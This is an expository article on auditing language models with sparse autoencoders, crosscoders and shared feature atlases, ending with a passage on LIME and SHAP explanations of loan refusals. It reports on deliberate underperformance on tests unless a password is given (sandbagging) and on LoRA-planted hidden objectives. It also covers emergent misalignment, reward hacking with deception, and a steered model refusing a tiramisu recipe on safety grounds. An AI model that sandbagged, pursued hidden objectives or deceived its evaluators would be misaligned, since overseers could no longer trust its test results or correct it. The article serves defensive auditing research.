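Minder and colleagues label a feature new if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its direction in the old version is at most a fifth as long as in the new one. They label it shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. The score depends only on length, so a feature with two equally long directions would count as shared even if they pointed in very different directions. An auditor should therefore also check the cosine between them.

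### How the L1 penalty makes old features look new

The L1 penalty on feature strengths can produce a near-zero norm for a feature that the old version also has. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, which they call *complete shrinkage*, a concept is present in both versions but contributes less in the old one, and the penalty can shrink its old direction to zero. The concept is still in the old version's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

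The other problem, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate features for the two versions. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 and a direction of length 1 in both versions. Leaving out μ, the penalties are:

One shared feature: 3 × (1 + 1) = 6

Two separate features: 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6

The reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favor the shared feature. An auditor would then report that the model had lost one concept and gained another, although nothing had changed.

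To fix this, Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with *BatchTopK*, a variant of TopK that sets the average number of active features instead of the exact number. The shared description needs one active feature and the split description needs two, so training now favours the shared one. BatchTopK also puts no direct pressure on the norms, which reduces shrinkage.

To count the false labels, the researchers calculated how much of each supposedly new feature's contribution best fitted the old version's activations, and how much best fitted the new version's. The first number divided by the second is near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for one that is equally present in both versions. They counted a label as false if this ratio was above 0.6.

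| Comparison | "New" under L1 | False | "New" under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

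The L1 crosscoder was least reliable for the narrower updates, which are probably more typical of the changes an auditor has to compare between releases. After reinforcement learning, 58 of the 59 features it marked as new were false positives.

BatchTopK found no new features in the two narrower comparisons. The training may have mostly reused existing concepts, but BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each version, or 1.2 in total, beats a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in the new version only. When they removed this bias, the crosscoder labelled more features as new, but the extra ones were more affected by decoupling. An auditor therefore shouldn't take an empty list as proof that an update introduced nothing.

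They also tested whether the labels tracked behaviour. They added features' contributions to the old Gemma model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring features from the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the difference near the start of a response by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, higher-scoring features did not reduce the difference more. Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed.

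A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one it now uses in new situations. Its vocabulary covers only the model versions it was trained on. If an auditor trains another crosscoder for the next release, she has to deal with the differences between training runs again.

### One feature across many fine-tuned versions

For short updates, a fixed SAE may be enough. OpenAI used one to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and on secure and insecure code. Each dataset had about 6,000 examples.

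They trained their SAE, which had 2.1 million features, on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pretraining data. They ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after each round of extra training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then *steered* the model with each of the top 1,000, adding the feature's direction to the activations and observing the answers. Ten features affected misalignment most. The strongest of these ranked tenth for increased activation, so it became feature #10, the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responded mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters.

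The rise in feature #10 separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is only a partial test of prediction, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. Auditors have more reason to be interested in the experiments that mixed good and bad training data. The feature rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

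The feature therefore gave an early sign that this kind of training could lead to misalignment, but it did not show that the model with 5 percent bad data was misaligned. An auditor who treated any rise in its activity as a failure might reject a harmless version. In another case, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to reward hack. That model also scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but it showed more deception on other tests.

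Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward because they already knew which behaviour to look for, they could easily reproduce it, and the extra training was brief enough for the old SAE to remain usable. They expected that longer training might require crosscoders instead. Anthropic's difficulty in linking features to changes over the much longer post-training of Mythos Preview fits that expectation, though it doesn't prove that the dictionary's age was the cause.

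A later study of other models gives the OpenAI result some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. They compared each with a copy trained on good answers from the same area, so that features for the subject matter would cancel out. In all four models, features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play increased, while features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant decreased. Each model had its own dictionary, so the study repeated the finding for a kind of feature, not for feature #10 itself.

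Steering confirmed that some of these features affected behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after the harmful training itself. But only about a fifth of the features that the researchers selected by label could induce misalignment. Features picked at random from the 200 that had increased most almost never did. Across all the models, the size of a feature's increase did not predict how strongly steering it affected behaviour, which agrees with Anthropic's finding in Mythos Preview.

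An auditor can therefore use a ranking of increases to decide which features to examine. But to judge which changes are the most serious, she has to intervene on each feature in the current version of the model.

### The same feature on different text

A feature may behave differently because the text has changed, not only because the model has. In reinforcement learning, both change together because the model writes much of the text in the transcripts. OpenAI used 44 fixed prompts, which avoided much of this problem.

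In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the input. They argue that unfamiliar text makes a model use a different part of its activation space. Suppose a dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). It can fully describe activations along that line, but if a new kind of text produces the activation (4, 3), the dictionary recovers only (4, 0) and loses 9 of the 25 units of squared length.

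Lim and colleagues call the distance between the two subspaces the *faithfulness gap*:

gap = ‖P(new text) − P(dictionary)‖

P(new text) is the matrix that projects an activation onto the directions that carry most of the activity on the new text, and P(dictionary) does the same for the dictionary's main directions. The paper proves that the avoidable loss lies between two fixed multiples of the squared gap between these matrices. The example has only one active direction, so the two multiples are equal. Its squared gap is 0.72, and the avoidable loss is exactly (25/2) × 0.72 = 9.

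The researchers tested dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B on more recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false answers. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how far the model's score for its output fell, on a normalised scale. A larger fall means that the features identified in the explanation mattered more. For GPT-2 on financial filings, the original SAE scored 0.667, and an SAE retrained on the filings scored 0.797.

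Their own method scored 0.809 without retraining. It rotates the dictionary towards the subspace that the new text uses, then adjusts the individual directions to fit about 2,000 new activations, which takes half a second for GPT-2. The gain was much smaller for a public SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.789 to 0.794. Closing the gap alone isn't enough. In one GPT-2 experiment with a related type of dictionary, rotation alone reduced the gap to zero but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.74 to 0.44.

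The method does not change the encoder, so every feature keeps its number and its strength on every input. But Lim and colleagues caution that a feature's meaning and causal effect also depend on its decoder direction, which does change. On a prompt where GPT-2 should predict "American", they added up how much the top three features favoured nationality words over other words. With the same feature strengths, the total was −0.55 using the original directions and +1.39 using the adapted ones. An auditor who adapts a dictionary should therefore publish it as a new version and check the labels again.

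Labels can also fail without any change to the dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. Karne used public SAEs and automatic labels for Gemma 3 27B, with 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian.

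The features do carry some meaning across languages. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation shared, on average, 39 percent of all the features active on either one, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that were active on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence and had a label describing its content. If the label were right in general, the feature should also be active on the other versions. These are the shares of cases in which it wasn't:

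| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but active on the same sentence in the other three forms. The failures follow how common each form probably is in training data, but Karne did not test that explanation directly. Because the selection relied on English and Russian, the comparison with Serbian probably overstates the difference between languages. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two alphabets, where Cyrillic failed 1.35 times as often at layer 53. A more general feature may also have become active instead, so the model may not have lost the concept.

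Failures like these can look like an improvement in the model to an auditor tracking drift. Suppose 1,000 English transcripts involve deception, and a "deception" feature misses them at the layer 53 rate for reworded English. It detects about 927. If half of next year's transcripts are in Serbian Cyrillic and the model deceives just as often, the feature detects about 790. The auditor would report a 15 percent fall in deception. She can guard against this by running every version of the model on the same texts, in all the languages its users write in, and reporting the results for each language separately.

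## Comparing five models with one reference dictionary

It is harder for an auditor to compare models from several companies than to follow a single model through its updates. Different models split text into different tokens and may compute activations of different lengths. If she trains an SAE on each model, she gets a separate list of features for each. Training a crosscoder for every pair of models doesn't help much, because each pair then has its own list.

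In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che train one dictionary on several models at once and then keep it fixed. They call these models the *reference panel* and the dictionary an *atlas*. Analysts label the atlas once, and an auditor connects each new model to its existing features.

### How the atlas works

All the panel models read the same text, and each produces an activation at a layer about 60 percent of the way through. One encoder E reads these activations together and computes a single list of feature strengths:

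z = E(h₁, …, hₖ)

Each panel model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

Training makes the sum of the models' FVUs small, and BatchTopK keeps most of the 65,536 strengths at zero. To attach a new model, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same neutral text. She leaves everything in the atlas as it is and fits one new decoder, so that the result comes as close as possible to the new model's activation:

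ĥ(new) = D(new)z

This is a linear regression, which takes little compute. But the strengths in z come entirely from the panel. If the "phishing" feature is strong on some prompt, the panel models represent phishing there, but the new model may not. So Wu and Che don't count an active feature alone as evidence about the new model. They also require that the new decoder give the feature a substantial direction, that the feature correspond to the behaviour under audit, or that it respond to an intervention.

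The atlas will fail to rebuild part of the new model's activation. Wu and Che train a second SAE on this remainder:

r = h(new) − D(new)z

Suppose z contains a strength of 2 for "dessert" and 1 for "recommendation", and the new model's directions for them are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If its activation is (2, 1, 3), the atlas rebuilds (2, 1, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 3). The second SAE, the *residual dictionary*, can learn (0, 0, 1) as a feature, and the auditor can look up which texts activate it. In practice the remainder also contains the linear fit's errors, so a residual feature is not necessarily a concept that the panel lacks.

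### Attaching Mistral and Qwen

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, and then attached the missing model to each. To see how much the description lost, they put the rebuilt activations back into the model and compared its next-token predictions with the original ones. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

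KL = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the probability the original model gives to token *w*, Q(w) is the probability it gives with the rebuilt activation, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical, and it becomes large when tokens that were likely under P become unlikely under Q.

Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. If the rebuilt activation lowers the 90 percent to 64, the KL divergence is 0.18. A drop to just over 46 percent gives 0.43, and a drop to just under 18 percent gives 1.25. The experiment's scores are averages of this divergence over many tokens. Qwen scored about 0.18 when it was on the panel and 1.25 when it was not. Mistral scored 0.43 when it was not on the panel, about the same as OLMo 2 did as a panel member.

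The table gives the FVU and the increase in prediction loss. Prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

| Model | FVU on the panel | FVU off the panel | Added loss on the panel | Added loss off the panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

When Qwen was on the panel, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above one half, but the model still predicted almost as well as before. When Qwen was off the panel, its FVU rose less than Mistral's did, but its predictions worsened far more. An auditor using FVU alone would have misjudged which model fits the atlas better relative to its own baseline.

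Wu and Che read the Qwen gap as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel's coverage. They point out that an atlas can represent Qwen well if Qwen is on the panel, so the gap is not a flaw in the atlas itself. That is reasonable, but the encoder reads Qwen's own activations only when Qwen is on the panel, and any model left off the panel would be represented less well without them. Mistral, the other outside model, gives a rough idea of how much less, but two models are too few to establish what a normal gap is.

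The atlas also lets an auditor read across a row to compare how strongly each model's decoder supports a feature, but a low value can mislead if the model also has low values for other features. One feature, which responds to requests for phishing emails and secret tracking, has support of 0.74 in OLMo 2, 0.59 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Qwen's values are low in all four published examples from that atlas, including 0.14 for a feature about robots and 0.15 for one about phrases like "allowed him to", so its 0.13 is weak evidence that it hardly represents requests for phishing or secret tracking.

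Steering gives better evidence that the features carry over. Wu and Che amplified atlas features connected with refusal in the two outside models, Mistral and Qwen. Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 percent and Qwen's from 74 to 98 percent, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### The layer matters too

A KL divergence is specific to one dictionary at one layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations of Llama 3 8B with SAE reconstructions at eight layers, one layer at a time. They measured KL in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats, the unit used above.

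| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% |

The SAEs were more accurate at later layers, and the layers that followed amplified the remaining error less. These differences between layers were much weaker in GPT-2, so the pattern doesn't hold equally for all models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also limited every SAE to a fixed number of active features. The SAEs' developers may not have trained them that way, so the losses could look worse than they are in normal use.

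Even at layer 30, the most likely next token changed a third of the time. An auditor who reports features from such a dictionary is describing a noticeably different model. She should report the KL divergence for the layer she used and the kind of text the audit covers.

### Planted objectives

To test the residual dictionary against a known answer, Wu and Che planted behaviours in Mistral and Qwen. They used LoRAs, small sets of added weights, to make copies of each model promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

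For each altered copy, they fitted a decoder on neutral text and collected answers with and without the planted behaviour. They then trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 features on these answers and ranked the features by how much more active they were when the behaviour was present. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three seeds for each of the two models). One of these features, for the dessert brand, responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

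On Mistral only, they compared this with an ordinary SAE and with a crosscoder trained on the altered model and Llama. The best feature for the objective ranked 12th on average in the SAE and 9th in the crosscoder, and both ranks varied by several places between runs. Both dictionaries needed 400 million tokens of training for every new target. Attaching a model to the atlas took about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts, after an initial 150 million tokens to train the atlas itself.

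Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the subtraction, in which the atlas removes shared vocabulary and chat formatting that could otherwise crowd out the planted objective. But the residual dictionary also had the advantage of learning from the audit transcripts. In the dessert run on Mistral, 59 percent of the dictionary's training tokens came from the answers meant to show the behaviour. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts might have done as well, but the experiment doesn't include one.

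The practical difference was also smaller than the ranks suggest. The top features from the SAE and the crosscoder were typically 9.7 and 10.7 times as active when the behaviour was present, compared with 8.5 times for the residual dictionary. An auditor who read the top twenty features would usually have found the objective with any of the three tools.

When Wu and Che suppressed the six features with the largest contrast while the model was writing, the planted behaviour fell from 100 percent of answers to 59 percent at a suppression strength of 14, 5 percent at 15 and zero at 16. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64. The features therefore help produce the behaviour while the model writes its answer. The control answers stayed free of the planted objectives, but their quality may still have dropped, and Wu and Che warn that the intervention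 can make answers generic.

The auditor in this test already had prompts that brought out the behaviour every time, so she could have found the dessert brand by reading the answers. She used the residual dictionary to find where in the model the behaviour came from. That is useful for an investigation, but the test doesn't show that she would have found an objective that her prompts hadn't already brought out.

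### Faults that the whole panel shares

If all the panel models flatter their users, the atlas will learn features for flattery. Those features will also reconstruct the new model's flattery, so almost none of it will reach the residual dictionary. In the earlier example, if the panel models also had the (0, 0, 3) part of the activation, the atlas would learn a feature for it and the remainder would be zero. Wu and Che acknowledge that their method treats anything the whole panel shares as normal. The atlas may even learn a fault that only one panel model has, since it has to reconstruct that model too.

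The flattery is still in the atlas, and an auditor who searches for it by name may find it, but nothing in the residual would lead her to search. This is the method's most serious limit for a standards-based audit. Comparison can show that a model differs from others on the market, but audit criteria usually specify what a model must or must not do, whatever its competitors do. Wu and Che suggest building a panel of vetted models, which would help only as far as the vetting had caught the fault.

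Their finding about Qwen's politics shows how much the results depend on the panel. They compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones, using Qwen and Mistral without any planted behaviour. For both models, the atlas features covered the topics of protests, surveillance, elections and the media. Qwen's residual features concerned how it treated those topics, and included emergency powers, closing media outlets during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Mistral's residual features also had political content, such as refusing protest permits for the sake of public order.

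Suppressing Qwen's features lowered its refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent. On another set, it lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 percent. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts about subjects like mathematics and recipes hardly changed. Each political set had only 20 prompts, sampled 50 times each, and an automated rubric scored the answers. Wu and Che withhold the political prompts because of their sensitivity, so another auditor would have to request them before repeating the test.

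The interventions are decent evidence that these features influence Qwen's answers to those prompts. Whether the features are unusual depends on the comparison panel, which here is Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, all trained in the West. Wu and Che say that a panel of models with origins closer to Qwen's might share the same framing. The features would then no longer count as unusual, even though Qwen had not changed.

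A comparison that treats neither model as the reference gives a more balanced picture. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with the newer Qwen 3 8B, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. One of Qwen's features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the feature was amplified and answered more truthfully when the feature was suppressed. One of Llama's features was for American exceptionalism, and it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. If the reference panel includes Llama but not Qwen, only Qwen's peculiarity is likely to show up as a departure from the norm.

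The party feature appeared in all five of Jiralerspong and Bricken's training runs, and the American feature appeared in four. They stress that most features exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. They also warn that "exclusive" describes only how a model represents a concept. Llama can encode information about party alignment without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

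### How much different models have in common

The atlas assumes that separately trained models share many features. Researchers call the extent of this sharing *universality*, and it is hard to measure. One method is to train an SAE on each model, then match features by how closely their activations correlate on the same text. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that this pairs only a minority of features across language models. But two SAEs trained on the *same* model often differ in many of their features too, so differences between the models may explain little of a poor match.

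Training one dictionary on all the models avoids that problem and creates another, because the training itself pushes the models to share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). At each training step they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting feature strengths to rebuild the activations of all three:

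loss = Σⱼ ‖A(j) − Z(i)D(j)‖

Here A(j) is the activations of model *j*, Z(i) is the feature strengths computed from the randomly chosen model *i*, and D(j) is model *j*'s decoder. The dictionary works well only if its features, computed from one model, predict the activations of the others.

Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three models. Because a feature can be active equally often on different images, a stricter test counts joint activations, where the models respond to the same part of the same image. For roughly the top 100 features, 50 to 80 percent of activations were joint, and the proportion declined further down the ranking. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that features with more joint activations mattered more for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation arises because features that are active more often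 tend to score higher on both measures.

Even with a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5, only 23 to 38 percent of the shared features had a match in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. A few features were specific to one model. DINOv2, for example, had some for converging perspective lines and tilted views, possibly because it was trained on different crops of the same image.

For language models, the *SharedSAE* results are the most encouraging. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Half the time, training selects the active features by a vote across the models, and the other half it uses one model alone. An auditor can therefore run the finished dictionary on only the model she is auditing, and the feature strengths come from that model. With the atlas, she has to run the whole panel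 on every text.

The shared dictionary performed slightly worse than a separate SAE for each model. It explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for the separate SAEs, and the KL divergence rose from 0.27 to 0.33. When each model chose its features alone, feature activations still correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. This correlation is better evidence than agreement during the joint vote, where the method makes the models use the same features. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

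Some models may not fit the reference dictionary at all. *One Adapter Pair per Model* screened candidate models before building a shared space. It fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and measured how often the map picked out the matching text from 4,096. Accuracy was at least 90 percent for the models that passed and at most 5 percent for those that failed. Good results from the models that passed are therefore not evidence about the rejected ones, and an auditor would do well to run a similar screen first.

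A good average can also hide a failure on the concept an audit is about. The same researchers trained simple classifiers for nine kinds of text in the shared space and applied them to OLMo 2, which they had attached to the shared space later. The average score fell only from 0.966 to 0.959, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the classifier for bias, which scored at least 0.956 on each of the original models, scored 0.853 on OLMo 2.

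### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Papers on shared dictionaries often appeal to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or in the kind of data they learn from. If a strong version of this were true, a shared vocabulary would become easier to build with each generation of models.

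In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence between models came from how similarity was measured. Similarity scores tend to rise simply because models get wider or deeper. When they corrected each score for what random shuffling would produce, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, three texts might sit at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one model and at 0, 1 and 10 in another. Each text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third text is much farther from the others in the second model.

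This correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the convergence can disappear because the correction applies to a maximum taken over many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

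An auditor can measure how well a given model maps linearly onto the atlas, and test the features she relies on, without waiting for the debate over convergence to be settled. Agreement about neighbours is not enough for an atlas, which needs a linear map between models, and even strong global convergence would not guarantee that a particular feature carries over.

### A team that could not compare features

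The lack of a common vocabulary was a practical obstacle in one realistic exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team trained five language models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify the underperforming models, and it classified one of the five correctly, or two once it could also train the models.

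The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two underperforming models, which the red team had made from it. In one of them, a feature labelled as acknowledging possible incorrect information was more active during tests without the password than with it. The researchers could see this only after adjusting for the feature's activity on ordinary chat, and only because they could compare the model with its unlocked version. The blue team had neither that version nor the original model. Taylor and colleagues also say that features are "generally not comparable between different SAEs in different models", and they remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

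That remark is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, and it concerns separately trained SAEs. It is consistent with the poor results of matching features after training, and it doesn't contradict the jointly trained dictionaries, which are designed to avoid this problem. Still, an atlas might not have won the game for the blue team. A model that promotes a dessert brand produces distinctive words that its residual features can respond to. But the red team had trained one of the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and its mistakes looked like ordinary ones.

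### Who chooses the words

In the atlas study, Wu and Che chose the panel, the training text and the size of the dictionary, and a language model wrote the feature descriptions from example texts. Any shared vocabulary involves such choices. Reusing one saves work, but a misleading label then carries over into every later audit, and people may be less likely to question it once it is familiar.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the problem goes beyond careless labelling. They assume that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, so even a machine concept that resembles "sentiment" probably differs from ours in systematic ways. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to see what they hoped to find. They propose new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people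 want to teach to machines.

They tried this by adding a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, and training only the numbers that represent that word. One such word stood for whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it rated its answers 3.2 on average, and it refused a request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This is a small example of how a familiar word can mislead, since few people would guess from the English word "good" that its opposite includes a refusal.

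One objection is that a longer description in ordinary language would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could also manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. They also reject the hope that larger models will come to share our concepts, and expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people.

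The objection has more force for an auditor than they allow. Her criteria use existing words, such as "discrimination" or "deception", and she can't judge a model against them using a term that only specialists understand. But she can keep the feature separate from the criterion. The feature's number identifies it, the description is a hypothesis about it, and she needs a separate argument, with example texts and interventions, to connect it to the criterion. Wu and Che treat their labels this way, and their template for audit reports includes each feature's number, the texts that activate it most, the causal tests and the reference panel.

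The choice of panel deserves at least as much scrutiny as the labels. A company that picked the panel for its own audit could choose models with the same weakness as its own, and the weakness would count as normal. It would be safer for a standards body or the auditors to fix the panel beforehand and publish it with the dictionary, so that outsiders could challenge both. The exact weights of the panel's models would also have to remain available, because the atlas can't compute its feature strengths without them. After an outdated panel is replaced, new reports can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because the same feature number refers to different features in different atlases. The auditors would have to run both atlases on the same models to tell a change in the models from a change in the vocabulary.

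## Explaining one refused loan

When a lender in the United States refuses a loan, it must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell him how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the detailed rules, dates this duty to 1976 in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a policy statement it has since withdrawn. The applicant wants to know what counted against him, not how the lender's model compares with last year's or a competitor's, and an auditor may have to check whether the answer he got is true.

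This is easy if the model just adds up points for income, employment and so on. A machine-learning model may combine its inputs in ways that make their effects harder to separate, so some lenders use *feature attribution*, a family of methods that divide responsibility for one output among the inputs. Here "features" means inputs such as income, which US credit law calls *factors*.

### LIME and SHAP

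LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose a model computes a risk score by multiplying an applicant's number of debts by his number of missed payments. He has two debts and three missed payments, so his score is 6. If the two numbers change by small amounts *a* and *b*, the score becomes:

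(2 + a) × (3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab

The last term is tiny when *a* and *b* are small, so LIME gives debts a coefficient of about 3 and missed payments one of about 2, which suggests that debts matter more.

SHAP uses *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. It needs a *baseline*, a reference applicant for comparison. Let v(S) be the model's output when the factors in group S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. With *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is:

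φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. This amounts to switching the factors from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when factor *i* switches. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

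With two factors there are only two orders. If the baseline is a person with one debt and no missed payments, they give:

| Order of switching | Score at each step | Due to debts | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Debts first | 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Missed payments first | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Missed payments get three quarters of the score. If the baseline is instead a person with no debts and one missed payment, the scores are 0, 2 and 6 when debts change first, and 0, 0 and 6 when missed payments change first. Debts then get (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and missed payments get (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Debts are now the main reason, although the model and the applicant are the same.

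Both calculations are correct. One explains why the applicant scores worse than somebody with a single debt and a clean record, and the other why he scores worse than somebody without debts who once missed a payment. In practice, analysts usually average over a group of baseline applicants. If the group contains only these two kinds of people, missed payments rank first whenever those with a single debt and a clean record make up more than 40 percent of it. A lender could therefore change the main reason it gives for a refusal by changing who is in the group.

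### How often methods disagree

The same problem occurs with real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

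The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is *feature agreement*:

feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

*Rank agreement* counts only the factors that have the same position in both lists. If one method's top three are income, debts and age, and another's are debts, income and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is one third.

The researchers compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. They used data on 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven factors each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty factors each, as well as news articles and photographs. Where a method relied on random samples, they used enough for the results to settle, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

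For a neural network that classified the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in multiple cases. The methods agreed more often on which five factors mattered most, but any two lists of five out of seven factors must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because twenty factors can be ordered in many more ways than seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when they worked with large regions of the image.

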